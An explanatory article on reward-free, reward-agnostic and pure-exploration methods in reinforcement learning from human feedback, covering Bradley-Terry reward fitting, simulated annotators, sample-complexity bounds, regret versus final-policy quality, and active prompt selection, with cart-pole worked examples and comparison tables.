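# Reward-free and pure exploration in reinforcement learning from human feedback

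## Learning from comparisons when the reward is hidden

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system when nobody can write down a numerical measure of good behaviour. People compare pairs of behaviours and say which is better, a statistical model turns their answers into a reward function, and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that scores highly under that function. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and video games, and it later became a standard step in training large language models. Human answers are expensive to collect, and the course of training determines which behaviours people compare. Pure-exploration methods choose those behaviours by how informative the answers would be, and aim for good performance only at the end.

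### A pole on a cart

A common exercise in reinforcement learning is to balance a pole hinged to a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The state is where the cart is, how fast it is moving, how far the pole leans and how fast it is falling. The action is the push. The laws of motion determine the transition, which gives the next state, or a probability for each possible next state, from the current state and action. A policy is the rule for choosing actions. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it as giving each action a probability in every state. Running a policy from start to end produces a trajectory, the whole sequence of states and actions.

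Ordinary reinforcement learning adds a reward, a number for each state and action, and looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. For the pole, a programmer can write a reward in a line or two. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the harder example of scrambling an egg, where it is not clear what function of the robot's sensor readings would work as a reward. A simple substitute often rewards behaviour that nobody wanted. People can still recognise a good attempt, even if they could not have performed it themselves.

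The same vocabulary covers language models. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, treat the prompt as the first state and each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action. The next state is the text so far plus the new token. Chi and colleagues treat the whole response as one action, so a trajectory has a single step, made up of a prompt and its response. This one-step case avoids a difficulty in the cart example, where some policy has to steer the pole to an interesting angle before people can judge what follows. A language model can in principle produce any response to any prompt, but there are far too many responses to try them all.

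### The feedback loop

Christiano and colleagues brought this kind of learning to deep neural networks, and most later work keeps the shape of their procedure. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) divides it into four phases that repeat:

1. The current policy, random at first, produces trajectories.
2. The learner picks pairs of them, and an annotator marks the better one in each pair. That answer is a preference label.
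3. A fitting procedure adjusts the reward estimate to agree as well as possible with all the labels so far.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more under the new estimate, and the cycle starts again.

In the 2017 experiments, annotators compared video clips of one to two seconds, cut from longer trajectories. They could also declare a tie or decline to compare. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and each task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time, with 700 labels for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game. The annotators judged less than 1% of what the policy did, and the reward estimate was used for the rest. This makes the method practical, but it also means that errors in the estimate can affect nearly all of the training.

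Language-model training starts from a model that can already write. Offline RLHF then goes through the phases only once, on a fixed set of labels, while online RLHF keeps collecting labels on new responses. Exploration during training is possible only in online RLHF, because the current policy can affect which responses are compared later.

### From labels to a reward estimate

Most of the theory assumes a linear reward. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the ground-truth reward of a state and action as ⟨θ, φ(s, a)⟩. Here φ(s, a) is a list of known features, θ is a list of unknown weights, and the angle brackets mean "multiply entry by entry and add up". Summing the features along a trajectory τ gives a vector φ(τ), and the trajectory's total reward is ⟨θ, φ(τ)⟩. (They shrink later steps by a constant discount factor,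 which the example below ignores.)

Suppose the cart has two features: the number of seconds the pole stays upright, and the drift, which is the cart's distance from the centre of the track summed over time. The ground-truth reward adds 0.5 for each upright second and subtracts 1 for each unit of drift.

| Trajectory | Seconds upright | Drift | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 2 |
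| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links these totals to the labels. The probability that an annotator prefers τ to τ′ is

P(τ ≻ τ′) = σ(⟨θ, φ(τ) − φ(τ′)⟩), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns a reward gap of any size into a probability between 0 and 1. A gap of zero gives one half. A's reward is 1 higher than B's, so an annotator prefers A with probability 0.73. B's reward is 2 higher than C's, which gives 0.88, and A's is 3 higher than C's, which gives 0.95. The scale of the reward therefore also measures how reliable the annotator is. If every reward were multiplied by ten, even the choice between A and B would be almost certain. Very lopsided comparisons make learning less statistically efficient, an effect described in the theory by a saturation constant, kappa.

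The formula depends only on differences in reward. As Chi and colleagues point out, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a given prompt does not change any of the probabilities. We can therefore learn from comparisons that one answer's reward is 2 higher than another's, but not whether either answer is good.

Fitting the reward means running the model backwards. For each labelled pair, let x be the feature difference φ(τ) − φ(τ′), and let y be 1 if the annotator preferred τ and 0 otherwise. Maximum-likelihood fitting picks the weights w under which the observed labels were most probable, or equivalently the weights that minimize

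−Σ [ y log σ(⟨w, x⟩) + (1 − y) log σ(−⟨w, x⟩) ].

This is logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, with feature differences as inputs. It has no intercept because swapping the two trajectories has to turn a probability p into 1 − p. The problem is convex, so standard software finds the best fit without getting stuck on a worse one. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also cap the length of w. Some cap or penalty is necessary with few labels, because if the weights happen to separate all winners from all losers, making them larger always improves the fit, and they would grow without limit.

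In a gradient update, one label changes w by an amount proportional to (y − σ(⟨w, x⟩))·x, the prediction error times the feature difference, so w moves only along x. B and C differ by four upright seconds and have the same drift, so x is (4, 0). A thousand comparisons between trajectories like these would give a precise estimate of the weight on staying upright but no information about the weight on drift.

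In practice the reward estimate is usually a neural network, fitted with the same loss. Christiano and colleagues averaged several networks and assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, because people still make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. The linear model can still describe part of such a network. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) keep a language model frozen and track uncertainty only in the final layer on top of it, which has about 512 parameters and is linear in the features it receives.

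### Scoring a policy under a reward withheld from it

The true value of a policy is its expected total ground-truth reward. In the linear model this is ⟨θ, φ(π)⟩, where φ(π) is the average feature vector of the policy's trajectories. The two usual performance measures, regret during training and suboptimality at the end, both compare true values, so computing them requires knowing θ, which nobody knows when the feedback comes from human annotators.

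Experimenters usually simulate the annotator. They take a task with a known reward function and hide the function from the learner. A short program uses it to answer each comparison, and the experimenters then use it to score the policy. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues do this with the cart-pole task, using the simulator's built-in reward. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) applies the same method in a benchmark of walking and manipulation tasks. It reports a policy's true return as a fraction of what ordinary reinforcement learning achieves with full access to the reward.

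A program that always prefers the clip with the higher total reward is more reliable than a real annotator, so Lee and colleagues also built flawed ones. One chooses at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Another flips 10% of its answers. A short-sighted one discounts rewards by 0.9 for every step back from the end of the clip, so a moment ten steps before the end has about a third of the weight of the last. Others call near-ties equal or skip pairs in which neither clip is good. The two learning methods they tested coped well with ties and skipped pairs, which even helped on a hard four-legged walking task. Wrong labels, from noise or flips, often led to poor policies. Noise of this kind is still the usual stress test, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts the same set of flaws.

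The difference between simulated and human labels varies by task. Christiano and colleagues tried both and scored the results by the built-in reward. On the simulated robots, human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on one task where human labels worked better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer an upright robot. They ran each task only once with human labels, so the comparison is rough. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones. The whole loss comes from a simulated walker, whose score on one dataset dropped from 108.1 to 90.8.

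A modest average gap like that may suggest that simulation is good enough, but only if the built-in reward is the right measure. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), a hand-made reward and a human annotator agreed on only 60.7% of pairs, excluding ties. The policy trained on the human's labels still flew the manoeuvre, both in simulation and on the physical machine. The hand-made reward missed part of what the annotator cared about, so a low score under it would have been poor evidence of a bad policy.

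People also disagree with one another. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites agreement rates of 76% among annotators whom OpenAI had screened for agreement and 63% among Anthropic's. Disagreement alone is consistent with the Bradley-Terry model, under which two people answering independently agree roughly 63% of the time when the reward gap is about 1.1. The model fails when the disagreement follows certain patterns, such as a cycle. For example, if three annotators rank three responses as ABC, BCA and CAB, each annotator is consistent, but majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no assignment of rewards can reproduce. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a reward representing the preferences exists if and only if they contain no cycle, and that any cycle of more than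 three responses contains a cycle of three.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a position paper, raises a more basic objection. It argues that annotators' answers often express no real preference, particularly on complex questions of value. If so, collecting more labels on such questions would give a more precise estimate of a preference that does not exist. Simulated annotators rule out both this possibility and cyclic preferences by construction, so experiments that use them can show how efficiently a method recovers a reward only on the assumption that one reward produced the labels.

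### Which trajectories to show

Even if that assumption holds, the first step of the loop has a problem. A random policy does nothing coherent, and Lee and colleagues note that its behaviours are too alike for an annotator to convey much by comparing them. With the cart, for example, the pole falls over almost at once in both clips. The first labels therefore yield a poor reward estimate, which the loop then optimizes.

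The effect of an error in the estimated reward depends on whether it overrates or underrates a behaviour. If the estimate wrongly rewards drift, the policy lets the cart wander, annotators prefer the trajectories that stay nearer the centre, and training on their labels corrects the weight. Overrated behaviour tends to appear in the comparisons as long as annotators keep making them. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their labels at the start of training, the estimate captured only part of the true reward. On Pong, the table-tennis game, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same volley repeated endlessly.

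It is harder to detect when the reward estimate underrates a behaviour. Suppose the estimate penalizes a hard, sudden push that would rescue a falling pole. A policy optimized for that estimate avoids the push, so no trajectory contains it and no label provides information about it. The estimate can therefore fit every label collected and still be wrong about the push. Choosing carefully which pairs to label does not help, because a selection rule can only pick from trajectories that the policy has already produced. Christiano and colleagues selected the pairs on which their networks disagreed most, and in some tasks this did worse than choosing at random.

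Xie and colleagues prove that this trap can last a very long time. They study a one-step problem with two actions, using Online DPO, a training method that adjusts the policy directly from the labels without fitting a separate reward. As is usual for language models, the objective penalizes moving away from the starting model, with strength β. For any β below about 0.087, there is a starting model so unlikely to try the better action that, with constant probability, every policy the method produces in the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the best achievable objective. That is 259 rounds at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. The proof uses a worst-case starting model, and a good pretrained model may well give every useful response a reasonable probability. But the result rules out relying on the policy's own randomness as a general solution.

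While the reward estimate is still poor, should people compare trajectories with high estimated reward or those most likely to reveal errors in the estimate?

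## What "reward-free", "reward-agnostic" and "pure exploration" mean

One approach is to ignore the estimated reward while collecting data and use it only at the end. Researchers have three names for this kind of approach, but don't always use them consistently. The definitions below go from broadest to narrowest.

- In pure exploration, only the final policy counts. The learner pays nothing for poor performance while it collects data, and it may look at rewards or labels along the way.
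- In reward-agnostic exploration, the learner collects its data without using the reward. Theory papers on numeric rewards add that the data must then be good enough to optimize each reward in a fixed, finite set.
- In reward-free exploration, the learner also collects without a reward, but the data must be good enough for every possible reward function, including one that an adversary picks after looking at the data.

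*Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) separates reward-agnostic from reward-free exploration in this way, but it uses "pure exploration" as a synonym for reward-agnostic exploration, which loses a useful distinction. Suppose an engineer trains the cart in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, and shows the learner every reward. The learner only has to deliver one good policy at the end. This task, known as best-policy identification, is pure exploration, but it is not reward-agnostic because the learner sees the rewards while it explores.

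### Explore first, plan later

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits learning into two phases. In the exploration phase, the learner runs K trajectories and may change its policy before each one. It sees states and actions but no reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and must compute a near-optimal policy from the recorded data, without running more trajectories. A good method needs only a small K. The motivation was that engineers often redesign a reward several times before they get the behaviour they want, and collecting new data for each version is wasteful.

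The analysis covers problems with few enough states to list them all. S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in a trajectory. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, so the total reward of a trajectory is at most H. To apply the analysis to the cart, we would have to sort its positions, speeds and angles into a finite number of bins.

Random actions are a poor way to explore such a problem, because a random walk can take exponentially long to reach a distant corner of the environment. Jin and colleagues instead train policies to go to each place deliberately:

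1. Pick a state s and a time step h. Invent a reward that is 1 for being in s at step h and 0 otherwise. A policy's expected total reward is then its probability of reaching s at step h.
2. Run EULER, an existing algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning, on the invented reward for a fixed number of trajectories. Keep every policy it tried, but make each one choose its action at random when it arrives in s at step h.
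3. Do the same for every other combination of state and step, and put all the policies into one collection.
4. Draw a policy at random from the collection, run it once and record the trajectory. Repeat this N times.

With enough training, the recorded trajectories cover the environment well enough that no policy can take any action in any state at any step more than 2SAH times as often as it appears in the data. Suppose the best policy for reaching s at step h gets there with probability p. EULER's policies for that target get there with probability at least p/2 on average. A random draw picks one of these policies with probability 1/(SH), and the policy then takes any given action with probability 1/A. Each action in s at step h therefore appears in a recorded trajectory with probability at least p/(2SAH), and no policy can take it there with probability above p.

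Some states are almost unreachable. In one example from the paper, the best policy enters a certain state once in a million attempts. No reasonable amount of data would show what happens there, so the guarantee leaves out any combination of state and step that every policy reaches with probability below ε/(2SH²), where ε is the suboptimality we are willing to accept. There are at most SH such combinations, and a mistake in any of them lowers the return by at most H, so leaving them all out adds at most ε/2 to the suboptimality.

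EULER is useful for states just above this threshold. If the best policy reaches a state with probability 0.001, a training method with an error of 0.01 might never find the state. EULER's error shrinks as the best achievable reward shrinks, and here that reward is also 0.001.

In the planning phase, the learner estimates the transition probabilities from how often each action in each state led to each next state. It can then run any standard planning algorithm on these estimates and the new reward.

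The same data work for every reward because rewards don't affect how the environment moves between states. A policy's value depends on how often it visits each state and action, and on the reward there. The transitions determine how often any policy makes these visits, so a learner with accurate estimates of the transitions can compute the value of any policy under any reward. Jin and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the error is at most ε for all policies and all rewards at once. The final policy is then at most 3ε suboptimal, because the learner may misjudge the best policy's value by ε, misjudge its own policy's value by ε, and lose another ε to approximate planning.

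### The cost of preparing for every reward

Leaving out constants and logarithms, this algorithm needs about

H⁵S²A/ε² + H⁷S⁴A/ε

trajectories. The part with ε² pays for the recorded data, and the part with ε pays for training the policies that reach each state. Jin and colleagues also prove that every method needs at least on the order of H²S²A/ε² trajectories. If the learner knows the reward from the start, the corresponding figure is H²SA/ε², so preparing for every reward costs an extra factor of S. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, describes this as paying for coverage in advance. In offline reinforcement learning, by contrast, the learner has to accept whatever coverage its data happen to have.

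A small example shows where the extra factor of S comes from. Suppose an action leads to one of ten states with equal probability, and we try it 100 times. If we fix in advance a reward that is 1 in five of the states and 0 in the others, our estimate of the expected reward will typically be wrong by about 0.04. But if an adversary chooses the reward after seeing our counts, it can set the reward to 1 only in the states that came up too often by chance, so that the errors add up. The typical error is then about 0.12, three times as large. Because errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, we need about nine times as many trials to get the same accuracy as before, a factor close to the number of states.

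Jin and colleagues left open whether a learner could avoid the extra factor if the rewards were fixed in advance but hidden during exploration. Li and colleagues showed that it can. For a fixed set of rewards, whose number may grow polynomially with S, A and H, their algorithm needs on the order of H³SA/ε² trajectories when ε is small enough. If the transitions may change from one time step to the next, which turns H² into H³, no method can improve on this rate, even for a single reward that the learner knows from the start. So for small ε, hiding the rewards during exploration barely increases the number of trajectories needed. For every reward at once, their algorithm needs on the order of H³S²A/ε² trajectories, a rate that Ménard and colleagues had already reached in 2021.

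Li and colleagues look for a single mixture of policies instead of training separate policies for each state. They choose the mixture that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of its visit probabilities over all states, actions and steps. Because the logarithm falls steeply near zero, neglecting any reachable state or action lowers the sum sharply. To find the mixture, though, the learner first has to estimate how often different policies visit each state, which takes so much data that the good rate applies only when ε is extremely small.

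Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, reduce the amount of preliminary exploration needed. They train one exploration policy in a single run with a changing reward. The reward for a state-action pair visited n times is 1/(c + n), for a constant c, so the least visited pairs give the highest reward. They also prove a lower bound of H³S²A/ε² for reward-free exploration with changing transitions, which Li and colleagues had conjectured. The extra factor of S is therefore unavoidable in that setting too, and the best existing algorithms are optimal up to logarithmic factors.

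The table compares the formulas for a problem with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, at ε = 0.1, which is 1% of the largest possible total reward. The formulas omit constants and logarithms, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

| Result | Rewards covered | Main cost | Preliminary cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | All | H⁵S²A/ε² = 2 billion | H⁷S⁴A/ε = 2 trillion |
| Li and colleagues | Fixed set | H³SA/ε² = 2 million | H⁷S⁴A⁴/ε = 16 trillion |
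| Ridel and Cohen | Fixed set | H³SA/ε² = 2 million | H⁴S²A/ε = 20 million |
| Ridel and Cohen | All | H³S²A/ε² = 20 million | H⁴S²A/ε = 20 million |

(The preliminary cost for Li and colleagues follows from the conditions in their theorem. Ridel and Cohen list it with H⁶, which would make it 1.6 trillion.)

For the fixed set, the main trajectory requirement exceeds the preliminary one only when ε is below a threshold. For Li and colleagues, that threshold is about 1/(H⁴S³A³), which here is one eighty-millionth. Ridel and Cohen greatly improve it to 1/(HS), or 0.01, but the preliminary requirement is still larger at ε = 0.1. Preparing for a few rewards takes 22 million trajectories and preparing for all of them takes 40 million, so most of the tenfold reduction is lost. Ridel and Cohen acknowledge that a gap to the lower bound remains when the required accuracy is low.

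### Why preferences need something more

In RLHF the planning phase starts with labels instead of a reward function, so the learner still has to learn the reward.

Jin and colleagues point out that a learner with numeric rewards could record them while learning the transitions, since it already has to visit every reachable state and action many times. A preference label carries much less information, because it does not show which steps made one trajectory better than the other. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates learning the transitions from learning the reward. Its algorithm, REGIME, first uses reward-free exploration to learn the transitions, then chooses pairs of policies whose trajectories will be useful for learning the reward.

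Learning the reward is a separate problem because good coverage of states does not guarantee good coverage of feature differences. Suppose that at each of ten steps a policy decides whether the cart is near the centre or far from it, and that drift is the number of steps spent far away. A data set contains trajectories with exactly five far steps, in every possible order, so they all have the same drift. Every position appears at every step, as does every move from one position to the next. Each move occurs in at least two ninths of the trajectories, so no policy could make it more than 4.5 times as often. Jin and colleagues guarantee a ratio of 80 for 2 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, so this coverage is excellent, and a learner could use the data to estimate the transitions very accurately.

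But every trajectory in the data set has a drift of 5, so the feature difference between any two is zero. We couldn't learn from any number of labels whether the annotator likes or dislikes drift. Jin and colleagues' algorithm would be unlikely to produce such a data set, but their coverage condition allows it, because the condition applies to each step separately rather than to the whole trajectories that an annotator compares.

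The opposite failure is just as easy to construct. If half the trajectories stay far away for all ten steps and the other half never leave the centre, comparing a trajectory from each half gives a drift difference of 10, the most informative difference this feature allows for finding the sign of the weight. But the data contain no moves between the two positions, so they don't show what happens when the cart tries to make one.

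One task can also be much larger than the other. A finely divided cart problem may have thousands of states, and the learner needs data about all the reachable ones to learn the transitions. If the reward has only two unknown weights, the labels need to cover only two directions. Zhan and colleagues use this to make the number of labels depend on the number of features, not the number of states. The learner can then collect many trajectories and ask for few labels, which is useful because labels often take more effort to obtain.

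The reward-agnostic guarantee, which requires fewer samples, also may not apply to a learned reward. Li and colleagues assume that the rewards in their fixed set are independent of the collected data. A reward estimate fitted to labels on those same trajectories breaks this assumption, because an unusual trajectory can affect both the estimated transitions and the estimated reward. The reward-free guarantee avoids this problem because it holds even if an adversary chooses the reward after seeing the data, but it requires more samples by a factor of S.

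If the reward is linear, we can probably explore with fewer samples. In Li and colleagues' analysis, the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rewards, so we could prepare for a fine grid of possible weights. The number of grid points is exponential in the number of features, so its logarithm is proportional to the number of features. The extra factor in the sample count would then be roughly the number of features instead of the number of states.

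In work on preferences, "reward-agnostic" often describes only how the learner collects data and doesn't imply a fixed set of rewards. Zhan and colleagues use it in this sense. They choose pairs of trajectories without any information about the reward, and the same pairs can be used for any reward that is linear in the features. A second annotator with different tastes could relabel the pairs, and the learner would not have to collect more trajectories.

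### Sorting methods by two questions

Because the names overlap, it is safer to classify a method by whether the feedback labels affect which trajectories it collects and whether it favours policies with high estimated reward while collecting them.

| Method | Do labels affect collection? | Does collection favour high estimated reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-free exploration (Jin and colleagues) | No, there are none | No |
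| Collecting before labelling (Zhan and colleagues) | No, they come afterwards | No |
| Random-reward exploration (Schlaginhaufen and colleagues) | No, though they arrive during collection | No |
| Posterior sampling (Schlaginhaufen and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, after a random change to the estimate |
| Optimism (Xie and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, with a bonus for uncertainty |
| Plain on-policy sampling (Christiano and colleagues) | Yes | Yes |

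Random-reward exploration and posterior sampling are two settings of the same algorithm. In each round, the learner draws reward weights at random and trains a policy for them. In posterior sampling, the draws centre on the current estimate of the weights, so the policies tend to do well under that estimate. In random-reward exploration, the draws centre on zero. Their spread depends on which feature differences the learner has already collected, not on their labels, so the learner could leave all the labelling to the end and still run the same policies. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues call this setting pure exploration and warn that its policies may be very bad during training.

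No method in the table has a "no" for the question about labels and a "yes" for the question about reward. The reward estimate comes from the labels, so a learner cannot pursue it without using them. Offline RLHF for language models comes close, because annotators compare fairly good answers even though no label has affected which answers they see.

### A borderline case

The remaining combination is a method that uses the labels to choose its comparisons but never seeks high reward. There is a good statistical reason to build one: the labels can help it avoid comparisons with predictable answers, which provide little information. In the cart example from the previous section, the annotator prefers trajectory A to trajectory C with probability 0.95. In logistic regression, the information from a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of the two answers.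 This is about 0.05 for A against C and 0.25 for an even choice, so an even choice with the same feature difference provides about five times as much information.

The learner needs an estimate of the reward to find the even choices, so it needs labels. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues discuss an uncertainty measure that weights each comparison in this way, using the curvature of the fitting loss, but they use the unweighted design matrix because it is easier to update after each comparison.

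A learner that always queries the pair of trajectories with the most information by the weighted measure is neither reward-free nor reward-agnostic, because the labels affect what it collects. Its data would also be less useful for a second annotator. Someone who cared only about drift would find different pairs hard to decide, and many of the comparisons chosen for the first annotator would have obvious answers. The learner is still doing pure exploration as long as we judge it only by its final policy, because it doesn't choose pairs by how good the trajectories are. It may well query two terrible attempts if it cannot predict which one the annotator will prefer.

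Christiano and colleagues selected pairs of trajectories on which their reward networks disagreed. This resembles pure exploration but does not qualify, because the trajectories came from a policy they were training to maximize estimated reward. The method therefore favoured high estimated reward before it selected any pairs. Classifying a method requires looking at how it produces trajectories as well as how it picks pairs from them.

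Suppose our learner has ruled out every policy that drops the pole at once as a candidate for the best. Ranking those policies more precisely would not change its final choice, so it should spend its remaining labels on policies that might still win, most of which have high estimated reward. The answer to both questions in the table is now "yes" for this learner, as it is for posterior sampling, even though we still judge it only by its final policy and not by its mistakes during training. Favouring high estimated reward can therefore help a pure-exploration learner when the comparisons that matter most for its final choice are between good policies.

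## Reward during training and reward of the final policy

Pure exploration does not penalize bad trajectories during training, which is reasonable in a simulator but not when every bad trajectory might break a robot. Theorists therefore measure the reward earned during training separately from the reward of the final policy.

### Two scores

Write V(π) for the true value of a policy π and V* for the true value of the best policy. In each of T rounds, the learner runs two policies, π_t and π′_t, and an annotator compares their trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues define the cumulative regret as

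R(T) = Σ [ V* − ½(V(π_t) + V(π′_t)) ], summed over rounds t = 1 to T,

and the suboptimality of the final policy π̂ as V* − V(π̂).

If the best cart policy is worth 5 and the learner compares policies worth 3 and 2, the round adds 2.5 to the cumulative regret. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula for language models, subtracting the average reward of the two responses shown from the reward of the best response to the prompt.

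A learner can earn a lot of reward during training and still end with a bad policy, or earn little and end with a good one. If it tries every policy equally often, it loses a lot of reward during training but may identify the best policy. Now suppose a learner runs the best policy in every round except 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when it runs a policy that earns 1 less. After 1,024 rounds its cumulative regret is only 11, but the last policy it ran is the worse one.

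Earning high reward during training conflicts more with learning a good final policy when the feedback consists of comparisons. A learner with numeric rewards can keep running the best policy and still learn more about its value. In RLHF, a round has zero regret only if both policies are optimal. If a prompt has a single best response, the learner must show the annotator that response twice to avoid regret, and the annotator's choice between identical responses is random, so it gives no information about the reward.

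### A limit from bandit theory

The multi-armed bandit is a simpler problem in which the conflict is easier to prove. A learner repeatedly picks one of K options, called arms, and sees a random reward each time. After n picks, it recommends one arm. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) proves that very low cumulative regret limits how fast the suboptimality of the recommended arm can fall.

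Suppose a method's expected cumulative regret is at most C·f(n) on every bandit whose rewards are all 0 or 1, where f is a growth rate and the constant C may depend on the bandit. Take any three or more arms whose probabilities of paying 1 are all different and all below 1. Then for at least one ordering of these arms,

expected suboptimality ≥ (Δ/2)·exp(−D·f(n)),

where Δ is the gap between the best arm and the runner-up, and D depends on the arms but not on n. The ordering matters because a method that always picks the first arm looks perfect whenever the best arm happens to come first.

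The best methods for minimizing cumulative regret keep it growing as ln n, where n is the number of pulls, so the suboptimality of the arm they recommend can fall no faster than some power of n. Equal allocation pulls every arm equally often and recommends the one with the best average. Its cumulative regret is proportional to n, but the suboptimality of its recommended arm falls exponentially in n.

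The proof relies on the chance that the best arm does badly at first. Suppose this arm gives a reward half the time but gives none in its first few picks. A low-regret method has to stop picking it early, because on another bandit an arm with the same record would be worthless. If the method picks such an arm about ln n times, that is 7 times in 1,000 picks, and the probability of seeing no reward in those 7 picks is 0.8%. Equal allocation among ten arms picks the best arm 100 times, and the probability of seeing no reward from it is below 10⁻³⁰.

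It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Bubeck and colleagues say the bound is really about very large n. With many arms and a moderate number of picks, equal allocation wastes most picks on bad arms. In their simulations with 20 arms, UCB, a standard optimistic method, gave better recommendations at moderate n. Equal allocation must eventually overtake UCB, but by then the suboptimality is usually tiny, sometimes below the computer's precision.

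The exponential advantage also disappears if we want one guarantee for all bandits, including those whose best two arms are almost equal. No method's worst-case suboptimality can fall faster than √(K/n), and equal allocation and UCB both come within a logarithmic factor of that rate. The guarantees that Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove for RLHF are also worst-case.

Pure exploration doesn't have to sample every arm equally. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), a survey, describes Successive Rejects, which runs in K − 1 phases and drops the worst-looking arm after each. Like the learner at the end of the previous section, it concentrates on the options that might still be best. The suboptimality of the arm it recommends also falls exponentially, at a rate that is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

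### A final policy from low regret

One can argue that pure exploration is unnecessary if the learner has low cumulative regret. If we draw one policy uniformly at random from the 2T policies the learner ran during training, the expected suboptimality of that policy equals the learner's expected cumulative regret divided by T. This is because cumulative regret sums the losses of all 2T policies, each with weight one half.

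For posterior sampling, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the cumulative regret is at most on the order of √(κd³T), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features, κ is the saturation constant and T is the number of rounds. Dividing by T gives √(κd³/T), so the bound on the random policy's suboptimality halves each time T quadruples. The learner therefore performs reasonably during training and also produces a good policy at the end.

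Conversely, Bubeck and colleagues turn any method with vanishing suboptimality into one with low average regret by alternating between exploring and using the current recommendation. The first exploratory pick is followed by one use of the recommendation, the second by two, the third by three, and so on, so only about 100 of the first 5,000 picks are exploratory. Steier describes a related result in reinforcement learning, that a method which limits the number of rounds with suboptimality above ε, for every ε at once, also has limited cumulative regret.

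However, the random draw can select a policy from early in training. If a learner loses 1 in each of its first 100 rounds and nothing afterwards, a random draw after 10,000 rounds has an expected suboptimality of 0.01, even though the latest policy is optimal. For UCB, Bubeck and colleagues get a better guarantee at large n by recommending the arm picked most often, provided the uncertainty bonus is large enough.

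The guarantee also covers only the average over the draw, so the policy we get could be worse. An expected suboptimality of 0.1 is consistent with one policy in ten losing 1 and the rest losing nothing. If we redrew before every use, the long-run average would meet the guarantee, but a user might still get the bad policy. To certify one particular policy, we would need more labels or a separate analysis. In theory, a single policy can match the average by taking each action in each state at each step as often as the whole collection does, but computing it requires the transition probabilities.

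Finally, the conversion gives no guarantee for other rewards. In most rounds, a low-regret learner behaves well under the reward it is learning, so its data may be of little use for a different reward.

### Choosing the prompts

A learner that ignores the reward it loses during training can also choose its queries more freely. *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (Brunskill, Karmarkar and Li, 2026) studies a learner that picks an action for a given context, such as a dose for a patient, and receives a numeric reward that is linear in known features. For a language model, the context is the prompt. The learner chooses both contexts and actions during exploration, but its final policy has to perform well on contexts as they naturally occur.

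This freedom to choose prompts makes little sense under cumulative regret, because the learner could choose the same easy prompt in every round, learn to answer it well and then incur no further regret, without learning to answer anything else.

Choosing the contexts helps most when rare contexts are informative. In one example with 50 contexts, a single context makes up 98% of cases and each of the others 0.04%. A learner that takes contexts as they come sees each rare one about once in 2,500 rounds. The best plan spends about half the rounds on the common context and 1% on each rare one. On problems like this, choosing the contexts improves the bound on the number of samples by a factor of up to d, the number of features.

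Brunskill and colleagues also tested the method on records of patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner that is hard to dose. It often needed 5,000 fewer samples than competing methods to reach a similar error rate, and on a set of joke ratings it sometimes needed 1,500 fewer. These results support choosing the contexts, but they don't show that pure exploration beats regret minimization, because the competing methods were also designed for exploration. The feedback in these tests was numeric. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) applies the same idea to comparisons between a language model's responses.

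### How often the policy will be used

Whether a better final policy justifies lower reward during training depends on how often people will use that policy. Suppose two methods each train for 100 rounds. Method A loses 1 unit of reward per round and ends with a suboptimality of 0.01, while method B loses 0.1 per round and ends with a suboptimality of 0.05. After N uses of the final policy, A has lost a total of 100 + 0.01N and B has lost 10 + 0.05N.

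| Uses after training | Total loss with A | Total loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 110 | 60 |
| 2,250 | 122.5 | 122.5 |
| 100,000 | 1,100 | 5,010 |

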